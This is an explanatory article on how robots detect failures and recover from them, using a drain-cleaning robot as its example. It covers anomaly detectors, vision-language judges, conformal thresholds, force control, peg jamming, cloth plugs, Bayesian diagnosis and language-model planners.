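Unfamiliar things are often harmless. In one test, researchers gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. In another, they crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. When the alarm thresholds were set using familiar scenes, most versions of the detector did worse in these tests, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. The researchers point out that many of those successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Setting the thresholds using successful runs in the changed scene helped, but no such runs are available for a situation that has never come up.

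One remedy is to check for anomalies only in relationships that matter to the task, such as the position of the gripper relative to the object. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) presents a detector that does this and needs no failure data. It reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4% across three real tasks, higher than the novelty detectors it was compared with. A drain robot built this way should react to a crooked grate but ignore new floor tiles.

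### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can judge a run from the video and the instruction, without access to the controller, so it is the easiest detector to add to an existing robot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 such models could judge whether the robot had succeeded in each of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

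The results depended mostly on what the judges had to detect in the video. They were good at seeing whether an object had moved to the right place, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its socket. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that shows whether the task succeeded raised the best model's score by about two percentage points. Based on these results, a model could probably tell whether the puddle is shrinking, but it shouldn't be the only check on whether the gripper is holding the cloth or a bar of the grate.

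Vision-language monitors are also slow during a run. In a simulated comparison by Park and colleagues, one took 2.3 seconds per step, while their own detector took a thousandth of a second. A two-second delay is acceptable for noticing a puddle but too long for catching a glass that is slipping. The monitor was also less accurate, at 0.71 against 0.84, although the scoring put it at a disadvantage by treating a whole run as a failure if the monitor judged a single frame to be one.

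### Setting the threshold

Most of the trained detectors output a score, and somebody has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from past cases. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Run the finished detector on *n* normal jobs that succeed and that played no part in its training, and record the highest score in each.
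2. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of normal jobs with a false alarm.
3. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new job exceeds that value.

With 99 successful runs and a 5% limit, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new normal job resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

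A 5% limit on false alarms needs at least 19 runs, a 1% limit at least 99, and a 0.1% limit at least 999. The 5% limit holds on average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate will typically be between 3% and 7%.

SAFE, FAIL-Detect and several later detectors vary the threshold over the course of a run, because scores rise and fall even in normal runs. The guarantee is still that at most a fraction α of normal runs will cross the threshold at any point.

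That guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it doesn't limit missed failures in any conditions. A detector that output random numbers would also meet it while catching only about 5% of failures. In unfamiliar conditions, the limit on false alarms no longer applies either, as happened with the green towel.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by deliberately varying the scenes and instructions. They added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded commands, ran the controller again, and used the new runs to train a SAFE-style detector and set its threshold. The detector separated failures from successes better than SAFE in changed conditions, in simulation and on a real robot. But somebody still has to think of the variations, and practising with different lighting and floor tiles doesn't teach a drain robot about cloths.

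### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of jobs are abnormal, the detector catches 90% of those, and 5% of normal jobs raise an alarm. In 10,000 jobs, 90 of the 100 abnormal jobs and 495 of the 9,900 normal jobs raise an alarm. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

The share of alarms that are real is even lower at the drain robot's rate of one unlisted situation in 200 jobs. The operator with 100 robots would get about 50 false alarms a day and four or five real ones. Staff who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may well stop checking the alarms.

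Robots fail so often in published tests that the tests don't show what share of alarms would be false when failures are rare. In the real-robot tests by Park and colleagues, over a third of the runs failed, and the best balanced accuracy was 0.97. If that means catching 97% of failures with false alarms in 3% of normal runs, then only about a quarter of the alarms would be real when one job in a hundred is abnormal.

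A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real. If false alarms fell to 1% of normal jobs and the detector still caught 90% of abnormal ones, almost half of the alarms would be real. At 0.1%, the share would be about 90%. But with a stricter threshold the detector usually misses more failures, and collecting 999 normal runs would take one drain robot about 100 days.

Adding a second check is often easier. After the first alarm, the drain robot can shut off the jet and measure whether the water is falling. If this check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so roughly three quarters would be real. The robot would also miss nine more abnormal jobs. Assuming independent errors is probably optimistic, particularly if both checks use the same camera, since foam on the lens would distort both.

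### Late alarms and needless ones

Whether it matters that most alarms are false depends on how much is lost by responding to them. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *F* the loss from responding needlessly and *M* the loss that a justified response prevents. Responding is worthwhile if *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a flood costs $2,000 and a cleaner's visit costs $20. Calling the cleaner then pays whenever the probability is above about 1%, so a detector whose alarms are 15% real is well worth having. Shutting off the jet for ten seconds costs almost nothing, so the robot can do that on much weaker evidence. It makes sense to give each response its own threshold, with a low one for pausing and a higher one for sending somebody across the building. (Conformal prediction can also help a robot decide when to ask a person, which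 a later section covers.)

The trade-off changes if the robot's response is expensive or dangerous. For example, a robot that stops while carrying a pot of soup still has to put the pot down somewhere.

It also assumes the alarm comes in time. Liu, Qing and colleagues measured how far into a failed run several detectors first raised an alarm, counting a missed failure as 100%. FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 on a set of simulated tasks, but its alarms came 81% of the way through on average. Diff-DAgger averaged 16% with a different controller, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The drain script runs for four minutes if the water never drains. An alarm at 81% would come after three and a quarter minutes, with the jet already at 100 bar, while one at 16% would come before the first pressure increase.

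A correct alarm can still be worthless if it comes too late for any safe response, which Tsai and colleagues describe as a separate way for a safeguard to fail. Designers should therefore work backwards from the response to decide when the robot must check for danger. If the water can rise 20 millimetres before it floods the corridor, and it rises 30 millimetres a minute when the drain is blocked, the robot has 40 seconds to detect the problem and close the valve. The original script is too slow because it doesn't check the water until 60 seconds have passed.

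## Telling when more force will not help

The drain robot's alarm indicates that the water isn't draining, but not whether a stronger jet would clear the blockage or pack it tighter. The same uncertainty arises whenever a robot arm pushes something that doesn't move. Many arms push harder by default, even if no programmer wrote a rule for it.

### How the force builds up

Many arms that touch things use stiffness control, which makes the arm behave like a spring stretched between its actual position *x* and a target position:

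*F* = *K* × (*x*_target − *x*)

*F* is the force and *K* is the stiffness. If *K* is 1,000 newtons per metre and the gripper hits an obstacle 5 centimetres short of its target, the arm pushes with 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. If the program then moves the target another centimetre forward, the force rises by 10 newtons, even though the program set only a position.

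Trained controllers can also keep pushing after a part jams. *ForceDelta-VLA* (2026) reports that in failed attempts to insert plugs and USB connectors, the planned movement often kept advancing after the connector had jammed.

Some controllers also have an integral term, which adds up the remaining error over time to remove small lasting errors, such as an arm sagging under its load. But an obstacle keeps the error from shrinking, so the sum keeps growing. With a setting of 200 newtons per metre-second, an error of 5 centimetres adds 200 × 0.05 × 10 = 100 newtons in 10 seconds, bringing the total to 150 newtons.

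Engineers call this windup. It is also dangerous when the obstacle gives way, because the arm reaches its target with most of the extra 100 newtons still stored and overshoots. At this stiffness, the spring would not cancel 100 newtons until the arm was 10 centimetres past the target, although the stored sum starts to shrink as soon as the arm overshoots.

Retry rules raise the force in larger steps, as the drain script does. *FORGE-plus* (Rah and Oh, 2026) reports that Tactile-VLA, a trained controller with touch sensing, increases its force after a failed attempt, and it tests a similar rule in simulation. That rule multiplies the force by 1.25 on each retry. Starting from 10 newtons, it would command about 38 newtons on the sixth retry, the average breaking force of the plastic gear in the paper's tests.

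### Limiting the force

The simplest remedy is a cap. With stiffness control at 1,000 newtons per metre, a cap of 20 newtons means never placing the target more than 2 centimetres ahead of the arm's actual position. The integral term needs its own limit, or the program can stop adding to it while the arm is touching something. (Legal limits on force near people come up in a later section.)

A moving arm overshoots when it hits something, so the contact force can exceed the cap on the commanded force. In simulation, Rah and Oh set the cap just below each part's exact breaking force, which a real robot could not know, and the robot still broke half of the fragile parts. Their normal cap for the plastic gear was about 10 newtons, roughly a quarter of its average breaking force.

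An engineer can also lower the arm's stiffness, which *Fast Skill Learning for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019) gives as one way to restrict contact forces. At 200 newtons per metre, the same 5-centimetre error produces 10 newtons instead of 50. The softer arm is less accurate, however, because 2 newtons of friction would hold it a centimetre off course, compared with 2 millimetres for the stiffer arm.

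For some jobs, a trained controller can do without force readings if the control loop beneath it is compliant. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested such a controller on erasing marks from a whiteboard, and it succeeded in all 40 runs. They credit the compliant loop, which kept the eraser against the board.

A robot should withdraw far enough to break contact before it retries. *PACE* (2026) describes a trained controller that hit the surface of a USB socket and then lifted and moved sideways at the same time. The controller didn't lift far enough, so the tip of the connector stayed on the surface and acted as a pivot. Each correction brought the gripper closer to the right position but tilted the connector further, until the connector jammed.

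### Jamming and wedging

*Quasi-Static Assembly of Compliantly Supported Rigid Parts* (1982), by the engineer Daniel Whitney, analyses how parts get stuck, using the example of a peg going into a hole. His MIT lecture notes, *Rigid Part Mating* (2004), distinguish jamming from wedging. Both can happen when a tilted peg touches the hole at two points, one on each side.

In jamming, the force points the wrong way. Suppose a robot pushes with force *F* at an angle *a* to the axis of the hole. The part of the force that drives the peg in is *F* cos *a*. The part that presses it against the wall is *F* sin *a*, which causes friction of *μF* sin *a*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. The peg moves only if

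*F* cos *a* > *μF* sin *a*

*F* appears on both sides and cancels. Doubling the push also doubles the friction, so the robot has to change the direction of the force instead. When the peg has two contacts rather than the one assumed here, any twisting of the peg also matters, and the range of pushes that work is narrowest near the mouth of the hole.

In wedging, the peg and the hole squeeze each other, and the forces at the two contact points line up and hold the peg in place however hard the robot pushes. According to Whitney, wedging can happen if the peg's tilt at two-point contact, in radians, is greater than *c*/*μ*, where *c* is the gap between peg and hole divided by the width of the hole.

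For a 9.9-millimetre peg in a 10-millimetre hole, *c* is 0.01. If *μ* is 0.2, the peg can wedge at tilts above 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. The risk of wedging is confined to the first 2 millimetres of insertion, because a peg tilted that far touches both sides of the hole by then. A robot that suspects wedging should pull the peg out, straighten it and start again.

In *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, Lim (2022) broke wedging into steps and confirmed them with force sensors under each half of a split hole. The tilted peg first touches both sides of the hole. A force then deforms the peg and the hole, which lets the peg tilt further. When the force stops, the peg springs back slightly, and the two contact forces line up and trap it. A robot can therefore cause wedging by pushing hard on a tilted part and then letting go.

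Pulling doesn't always release the part either, because parts can jam and wedge on the way out (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *Peg–hole disassembly using active compliance*). *Characterizing the mechanics of rectangular peg–hole disassembly* (Goli, Aflakian and colleagues, 2024) counts 26 ways for a rectangular peg to touch the hole during removal, 16 of them related to jamming. A rectangular drain grate in its frame is a similar shape, so the drain robot may jam the grate if it lifts one side faster than the other.

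Both studies found that removal works best when the arm is controlled so that the peg pivots about its tip, inside the hole, rather than about the gripper. The peg then straightens as it comes out. If it still won't move, a pulsating pull may help. In Lim's simulations, when the force was low, a pulsating pull freed a wedged peg with less total effort (force multiplied by time) than a steady pull, except at the very lowest forces, where the steady pull did better.

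### The cloth as a plug

A cloth is soft, so it gets stuck differently from a peg. Pushing on one end squeezes it lengthwise, which makes it bulge against the pipe wall. The friction there takes up some of the push, so the next stretch of cloth receives less. The Janssen model, which engineers developed for grain in silos, turns this into a formula. To move a plug, the stress on the near end must be

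far-end resistance × exp(2*μkL*/*R*)

Here *μ* is the coefficient of friction between cloth and pipe, *k* is the ratio of sideways to lengthwise stress, *L* is the length of the plug and *R* is the radius of the pipe. The far-end resistance is the force from whatever holds the plug back at its other end, such as a bend or a ledge.

If *μ* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and the plug is twice as long as the pipe is wide (*L* = 4*R*), the exponent is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and exp(2.4) is about 11. The robot must push about 11 times as hard as the resistance at the far end, because the wall takes up about 91% of the push. Doubling the plug's length would raise the factor to about 120.

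Ovarlez and Clément, in *Slow dynamics and aging of a confined granular flow*, tested the model by using a piston to push steel beads up a vertical cylinder. The resistance grew exponentially with the height of the column, as predicted. When the beads were tightly packed at the start, the peak resistance implied a value of *μk* about 25% higher than during steady sliding. The same increase in the cloth would raise the factor from 11 to about 20 at the same length. A stronger jet could therefore make the next push less effective by packing the cloth more tightly.

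The drain calculation makes several simplifications:

- **Material.** A cloth isn't a column of beads. *Elastic medium confined in a column versus the Janssen experiment* finds that an elastic solid follows the same law, but a crumpled wet cloth may have a much lower *k*. At *k* = 0.2, the factor is only 2.2.
- **Existing pressure.** A cloth stuffed into a pipe presses on the wall before anyone pushes it, which adds friction that the formula leaves out.
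- **Water.** The formula treats the jet as a piston on the near end. If water instead seeps evenly through the cloth, it drags on the whole length, and the same assumptions give a factor of about 2.6.

The factor of 11 is therefore an illustration, not proof that the jet would fail to move the cloth. But moving the cloth further down the pipe wouldn't help.

Pulling from the near side reduces friction instead, because the cloth stretches, becomes narrower and presses less on the wall. It also moves the cloth away from whatever is blocking it at the far end. Nobody can pull a column of loose beads, but Ovarlez and Clément reversed the friction by lowering the piston. The force on the piston then levelled off as the column got taller, instead of growing exponentially. A cloth can still snag on a rough joint and tear, so the pulling force needs a limit as well.

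### A safe way to probe

A robot can often tell these cases apart with a few gentle movements. *Contact Harness* (2026), in which a vision-language model directs a robot arm, gives an idea of how gentle they should be. Its instructions for tilting an object up against a wall set a soft force limit of 10 newtons and steps of 5 to 10 millimetres, with a new observation after each step or short series of steps.

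With the jet off, the drain robot could probe the grate, and then whatever lies under it, like this:

1. Hold the gripper clear of everything, set the force reading to zero and take a picture.
2. Push a few millimetres, stop at 10 newtons and release.
3. Grip the object and pull it gently, with the same limit.
4. Twist it a few degrees each way.
5. Take another picture and compare it with the first.

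| Result | What it suggests | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The object moves under a push and stays there | It is free, or only stiff | Continue, with more force if necessary |
| It gives under a push and springs back | It is soft or flexible, perhaps a cloth | Pull it out |
| It resists a straight push and the sensor shows a large sideways force | It has jammed | Reduce the sideways force, then try again |
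| It resists a push but comes loose when pulled | It was wedged, or something lies behind it | Take it out completely and look |
| It slides more easily while twisting | Friction is holding it | Pull gently while twisting |
| Nothing moves it | A screw or something out of sight may be holding it | Look for a fastener, or call a person |

Twisting helps because friction acts against the direction of movement. Once the object is turning, most of the friction opposes the turn, so a lighter pull can slide it out.

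The robot should change one thing at a time, so that it's clear which change helped. *Contact Harness* uses the same rule for inserting a peg. The model adjusts either position or rotation to reduce the sideways force. Each result in the table could have other explanations, and the next section covers how to weigh them.

A single force reading is poor evidence that an action has failed. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a connector meets strong resistance both when it clicks home and when it hits the panel beside the socket. Its detector therefore uses the recent history of force and movement, and confirms a failure only if the detector's score stays high for some time.

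Rah and Oh define a jam similarly, as continued contact without net progress over a period, so a part that slowly grinds its way in doesn't count. If their detector gives a false alarm, the robot lifts the part and tries again, which takes a little time but no extra force.

### When more force is right

A valve that nobody has turned for years may need more torque, and a robot that always stopped when it met resistance would never open it. The robot can increase the torque in small steps and check the handle after each one. If 5 newton-metres turns the handle by 2 degrees and 7 newton-metres turns it by another 5 degrees, and the handle stays where it is after each turn, the extra torque is working. If the handle springs back each time, the robot is only bending something.

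If the valve hasn't moved when the robot reaches its force cap, the robot can test it by turning it slightly the other way, since the valve may already be at the end of its travel. The cap should depend on the weakest part that the force passes through, which may be a plastic handle on a steel stem.

Parés-Morlans and colleagues make the same distinction for inserting a plug. In a successful run, the force rises when the plug touches the socket, falls to nearly zero as the prongs enter the holes, and rises sharply when the plug is fully in. In what they call a precision failure, the plug presses against the rim, and the force climbs and levels off without that drop, so pushing harder will not help. In a force failure, the prongs have entered but the robot stops too soon, so it should push harder. The robot can tell the two failures apart by whether the force dropped after first contact.

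*Vision-Force Admittance Learning for Peg Insertion into a Movable Hole* (2026) applies a similar idea to installing fasteners. The controller checks for the force peak that occurs when a fastener engages. If the force passes a limit without that peak, the robot moves up and starts again. *SI-Diff* (2026) adds force, but only after a search has lined up the peg with the hole. It records how fast the peg moves when it is free, and applies extra force if the peg later slows below that speed.

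Pressing harder in the wrong case can fail or break parts, as Rah and Oh's simulations show. In these, a gear slipped in the gripper and tilted by 7 to 10 degrees, too far to fit on its shaft. Pressing harder fixed none of these jams with one type of gripper, and with another it broke 96% of the fragile gears.

The alternative tested was a language model that read a short text summary of the forces and chose one of five actions: withdraw and approach again, wiggle, rotate, regrip the part, or give up. It could not raise the force limit. With the model, the robot recovered from 40% of the jams with the first gripper and 64% with the second. Only regripping the gear could correct the tilt. Handwritten rules that used the same summary never selected that action, and the robot recovered from none of the jams with them. The robot also got the exact position of the parts from the simulator, so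 a real one would probably do worse.

### Trained controllers that use force

A vision-language-action model that relies on cameras has little information to act on when the gripper hides the point of contact, or when a part stops moving for a reason the camera can't see. Since 2025, several groups have added force readings to these models.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ForceVLA*, added force readings to π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Their system processes the images and the instruction, then combines the result with the force readings in a set of small specialised networks. Another network selects which of these to use at each moment. The researchers trained the system on 244 demonstrations of five tasks: inserting a plug, inserting a USB drive, pressing a pump bottle, wiping a whiteboard and peeling a cucumber.

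ForceVLA, which uses force readings, had an average success rate of 60.5%, compared with 37.3% for π0 without them. When a USB drive didn't go in, ForceVLA turned it or gripped it again, while the other controllers repeated the failed movement or pushed too hard. Feeding the raw force readings into π0 raised its success rate only to 40.2%, and doing the same with a faster version of π0 cut its rate from 31.0% to 14.2%.

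ForceVLA still outputs only positions, so the force depends on how far the target position lies beyond the obstacle, as in the spring formula. *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) has the network output a target force as well. When the researchers turned a vase while the robot was wiping it, the arm slid along the new surface, whereas the other controllers kept to their original path and often overloaded the arm.

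Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare, because the tasks differ. ForceVLA averaged 60.5% in its developers' tests but much less in two later ones:

| Controller | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Parés-Morlans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, no force readings | 37.3% | 18% | – |
| π0.5, no force readings | – | 31% | 39% |
| ForceVLA | 60.5% | 35% | 40.5% |
| ForceVLA2 | – | 66% | – |
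| FACT | – | – | 66% |

Parés-Morlans and colleagues, who developed the FACT controller, rebuilt ForceVLA on π0.5, a newer version of π0, and found that it performed barely better than π0.5 alone.

Much of FACT's improvement came from a change in training rather than from force readings. Models of this kind produce a movement by starting with random numbers and refining them in steps. The researchers had the model practise the last, finest steps more often, which helps with corrections of less than a millimetre. That change alone raised average success from 39% to 56%, and adding force readings raised it to 66%.

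The researchers also checked whether each controller used its force sensor, by training and testing it with random noise in place of the readings. With noise, FACT's success rate fell from 60% to 5% at inserting a key to the right depth, and from 75% to 17.5% at pushing a button until it locked. ForceVLA did significantly worse only with the key. TA-VLA, another controller with force input, showed no significant change on any of the three tasks, so its sensor apparently contributed little. Anyone buying a robot with "force sensing" could ask for the results of such a test.

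Past force readings mattered more than the latest one. Without the readings from the previous two seconds, FACT's success rate on the button task fell to 12.5%.

Newer systems concentrate on when and how to use force readings. *FR-VLA* (2026) learns from the images and instruction how much weight to give the readings at each stage of a task. In *FAWAM*, He, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the forces the robot's next movements should cause, and to correct the movements when the measured forces differ. They report average success rates 36.25% higher than controllers using only vision and 21.25% higher than other controllers with force input. Comparing predicted and measured forces is the same kind of check as comparing the water level with the level the drain robot expected, but the robot does it many times during one movement.

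These tests mostly involve plugs, buttons and surfaces to wipe, and none includes a blocked pipe. The closest task to feeling for a cloth under dirty water is probably one in Li and colleagues' tests, where the robot probes a box of sand with its gripper to find a plate. ForceVLA2 could try again after a failed grasp, but it retrieved the plate in only 35% of 20 attempts. The next best system succeeded in 15%.

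At that level of reliability, a network shouldn't be able to set its own force limit. Rah and Oh's simulated robot enforces the limit in the fast control loop, outside the language model, and overwrites any change the model makes to it. The drain robot could use a similar fixed rule that blocks any increase in jet pressure until a probe has shown that the blockage isn't a cloth.

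## Finding the cause and choosing a different action

After an alarm or a gentle probe, the drain robot has stopped its jet and gathered some evidence, but the floor is still wet. What it should do next depends on what is blocking the drain. General knowledge helps here, since people drop cloths, grease builds up in pipes and old pipes collapse, whether or not a programmer wrote a rule about it. A robot can use such knowledge to turn an alarm into a new plan:

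1. List the possible causes and estimate how likely each one is.
2. Choose a cheap test whose result would differ from one cause to another.
3. Take the action that suits the most likely cause.
4. Measure whether it worked, and go back to the list if it didn't.

### Working out what blocks the drain

Suppose that when water stands on the floor, the cause is a lodged object 50% of the time, grease 35% of the time and a collapsed pipe 15% of the time. Suppose also that one of the script's 60-second pressure steps fails 95% of the time if the cause is a lodged object, 30% of the time if it is grease and 98% of the time if it is a collapsed pipe. All these figures are invented.

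After a step fails, the robot can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible cause. It multiplies each cause's probability by the chance that the cause would produce the observed result, then divides by the total so the results add up to one. After one failed step, the products are 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 and 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.147. They total 0.727, so the probability of a lodged object rises from 0.50 to 0.475 / 0.727, or about 0.65.

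| Cause | At the start | Chance that a step fails | After one failed step | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodged object | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Grease | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Collapsed pipe | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Grease is the only one of the three causes that pressure usually clears, so each failure makes it less likely that more pressure will work. The chance that the next step drains the water is 27% at the start, 14% after one failure and below 8% after two.

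The alternative is to lift the grate and look. Suppose this takes three minutes and the robot removes half of the objects it finds. After two failed steps, lifting the grate has a 36% chance of clearing the drain, or 12 percentage points per minute, compared with fewer than 8 for a third step. After only one failed step, lifting the grate gives 11 points per minute and a second step gives 14, so a second step is defensible on time alone. But a stronger jet can also pack a cloth tighter and spread the water.

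The robot also learns more by looking, and either result gives it a sensible next action. A third failed step would raise the probability of a lodged object only from 0.72 to 0.74. If the camera detects nine out of ten lodged objects once the grate is off, an empty view raises the probability of a collapsed pipe from 0.23 to 0.65, and the robot should call a plumber.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent for a given cause, so failing at 60 bar doesn't change the chance of failing at 80. This is probably false. Grease hard enough to withstand one step is more likely to withstand the next, and a cloth gets harder to shift each time. In the extreme case, where the second step always repeats the result of the first, the second failure adds no information and the probabilities stay at 0.65, 0.14 and 0.20. A third step would then also be certain to fail, so looking is still the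 better choice.

A more serious weakness is that the probabilities of the three causes add up to one, which leaves no room for a full main sewer or anything else that isn't on the list. A designer can reserve, say, 0.10 for "something else", scale the others down and assume that pressure fails 95% of the time in such cases. After two failed steps, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.14. This gives the robot a reason to look before it pulls, and to call a person if nothing on the list fits, although the entry doesn't specify what to do.

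### How exact the diagnosis has to be

A robot needs to know enough about a failure to choose its next action, which doesn't always require knowing the true cause. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) shows this with 386 blocked attempts by a robot using tools with two hands. The researchers replayed each attempt with different corrections. Changing the timing of the hands fixed 127 of 133 timing failures, and pushing harder fixed 81 of 134 attempts that had too little force. The other 119 attempts had both problems. Applying both corrections fixed 81 of them, while changing the timing alone fixed three and pushing harder alone fixed none.

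A program that named a single cause repaired 211 of the 386 attempts within two tries. A simpler procedure repaired 297. It checked whether the hands' movements had overlapped, applied the matching correction, and applied both corrections if that failed. Knowing the true cause in advance repaired no more attempts within two tries, but it repaired 289 on the first try, compared with 200 for the simpler procedure. Applying both corrections from the start also repaired as many within two tries, but the robot pushed harder in all 386 attempts, compared with 323 under the simpler procedure. In a drain, an unnecessary push might wedge the cloth.

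When AI models get a diagnosis wrong, the main reason seems to be that they lack predictions of how the robot would behave under each possible fault, rather than that they choose poor tests. *RoboDx* (2026) asked models to find faults in robot software by requesting tests. Anthropic's Opus gave 52 wrong answers, and in 46 of them the tests it had already run were enough to single out the true cause. In one task, a robot with only the suspected steering fault would finish its mission in 20 seconds, but the real system took 22, so that fault alone couldn't explain the delay. When given such predictions from a simulator, every model named the cause on almost every task. From the observations alone, four models were right on only 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. They did worst when two faults occurred together, with at most five right out of 50, though the prompt hadn't mentioned that a cause could consist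 of two faults.

In the drain example, the predictions are the column of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.98. A language model can easily list cloths, grease and collapsed pipes as possible causes, but those three numbers are probably harder for it to get right. An engineer could measure them by blocking a test drain in each of the three ways.

A trained statistical model can also provide such predictions. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) describes one that examines a plan after the system has rejected it. The model calculates how plausible the chosen value is for each setting in the plan, identifies the setting with the least plausible value as the cause and recommends a better range. It can only select a cause from the variables someone included, so it would not propose a cloth on its own.

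A diagnosis should also be allowed to end without identifying a cause. The prompts in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) give a model a lettered list of possible causes and, in one version, the option to answer that the observations don't determine the cause. Without that option, the model has to guess when the observations are inconclusive, and the robot would then act on the guess.

Finding the correct cause is only part of recovering from a failure. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) scores a model separately on identifying whether the action failed, why it failed, which step to return to, and the exact repair. If a model were right 90% of the time on each of the four, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 66% of the time.

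### Rules and planners that work with known parts

The oldest source of general knowledge is a set of facts and rules that engineers write. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair*, use rules to record exactly which condition of a task is unmet, such as that the plate is not in front of the stove. This is much more useful to a robot than a score of 0.4 would be. After a correction, the program checks the same condition again before accepting the result. On one group of simulated tasks, 94% of the corrected cases passed. But the corrections moved objects directly in the simulator's memory, without a robot arm, so the figure doesn't show that a robot could carry them out.

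A symbolic planner goes further than fixed rules. It has a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it causes, and it searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. If no sequence exists, an ordinary planner gives up. At Tufts University, Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, gave a planner a way to go on (the work dates from 2025):

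1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and picks out parts from a list of known ones, such as a drawer or a hinged door.
2. A part may work in several ways, so the program builds several simulations. In one the handle turns, in another it only pulls.
3. The program picks one simulation at random and learns by trial and error what has to happen to the objects to reach the goal.
4. The robot tries this on the real object.
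5. If the result contradicts a simulation, the program deletes that simulation and picks another.

The researchers set a robot arm in front of an IKEA toy kitchen and told it to move a plush food item from the top cabinet to a pot. They had removed the planner's knowledge of how to open the cabinet. The arm gripped the handle and tried to twist it. The effort in its wrist exceeded a limit, so the program rejected the hypothesis that the handle turns. The arm then pulled, the door opened, and the ordinary planner resumed control to fetch the food.

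This is close to what the drain robot needs, because a measured failure changed the robot's understanding of the mechanism and therefore its next action. However, this was a single demonstration, and the researchers forced the wrong first choice and told the system where the food was. The program also deletes an explanation after one contradiction, whereas Bayes' rule only makes it less likely. If the gripper had slipped on a handle that could turn, the program would have deleted the correct explanation.

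The cabinet was new to the robot, but somebody had already supplied models of the parts that could make up its mechanism. A planner of this kind could handle a new arrangement of grates, pipes and cloths, but it could simulate a cloth only if somebody had put cloths on the list of parts.

### Language models that choose among skills

Language models reduce the need for such lists because their training text covers cloths, drains and many other things. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to break a task into small steps. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives the example of cleaning up a spill, where the model's general knowledge includes that a placemat makes a poor rag.

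For each skill in a fixed set, SayCan multiplied a language model's rating of how useful the skill would be for the task by an estimate of its chance of success in the robot's current situation. The robot then used the skill with the highest product. Suppose that, with the grate in place, "pull out the cloth" scores 0.5 for usefulness but 0.05 for chance of success, while "lift the grate" scores 0.3 and 0.8. The products are 0.025 and 0.24, so the robot lifts the grate first.

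A plan like this still goes wrong if a step fails and the language model gets no report of the failure. Inner Monologue, a follow-up from Google later in 2022, added the results of each step to the model's text input so that the model could change the plan. Most current systems that use a language model to direct a robot use some version of this loop.

Google's newest model of this kind is Gemini Robotics ER ("embodied reasoning") 2, released in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a high-level brain that plans the steps, follows the video feed and calls other programs as tools, such as a vision-language-action model for the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new movement model in November. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that this model works with an embodied-reasoning model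 and runs on cloud servers, which adds delay.

ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving. It scored 91.3% on finding the moment in a video when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of just under a second. It was much weaker at judging progress. It was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. Google reports that competing models scored lower, but a robot that misjudges its progress that often needs another way to tell whether a repair is working.

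HomeBody, from Stanford University and Caltech, uses GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, to direct a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra calls five skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and specifies what should happen and where. A laptop calculates the arm movements without a trained movement model. According to the Berliner Zeitung, the robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, choosing where to look, and builds a digital copy of the room so that it can remember objects it no longer sees.

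In one task, the robot collected bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In another, a person who had forgotten their medicine asked the robot to fetch it and to throw out a bad carton on the way. Nobody told the robot where the tablets were, so it searched its stored pictures, found the drawer, opened it and handed the tablets over.

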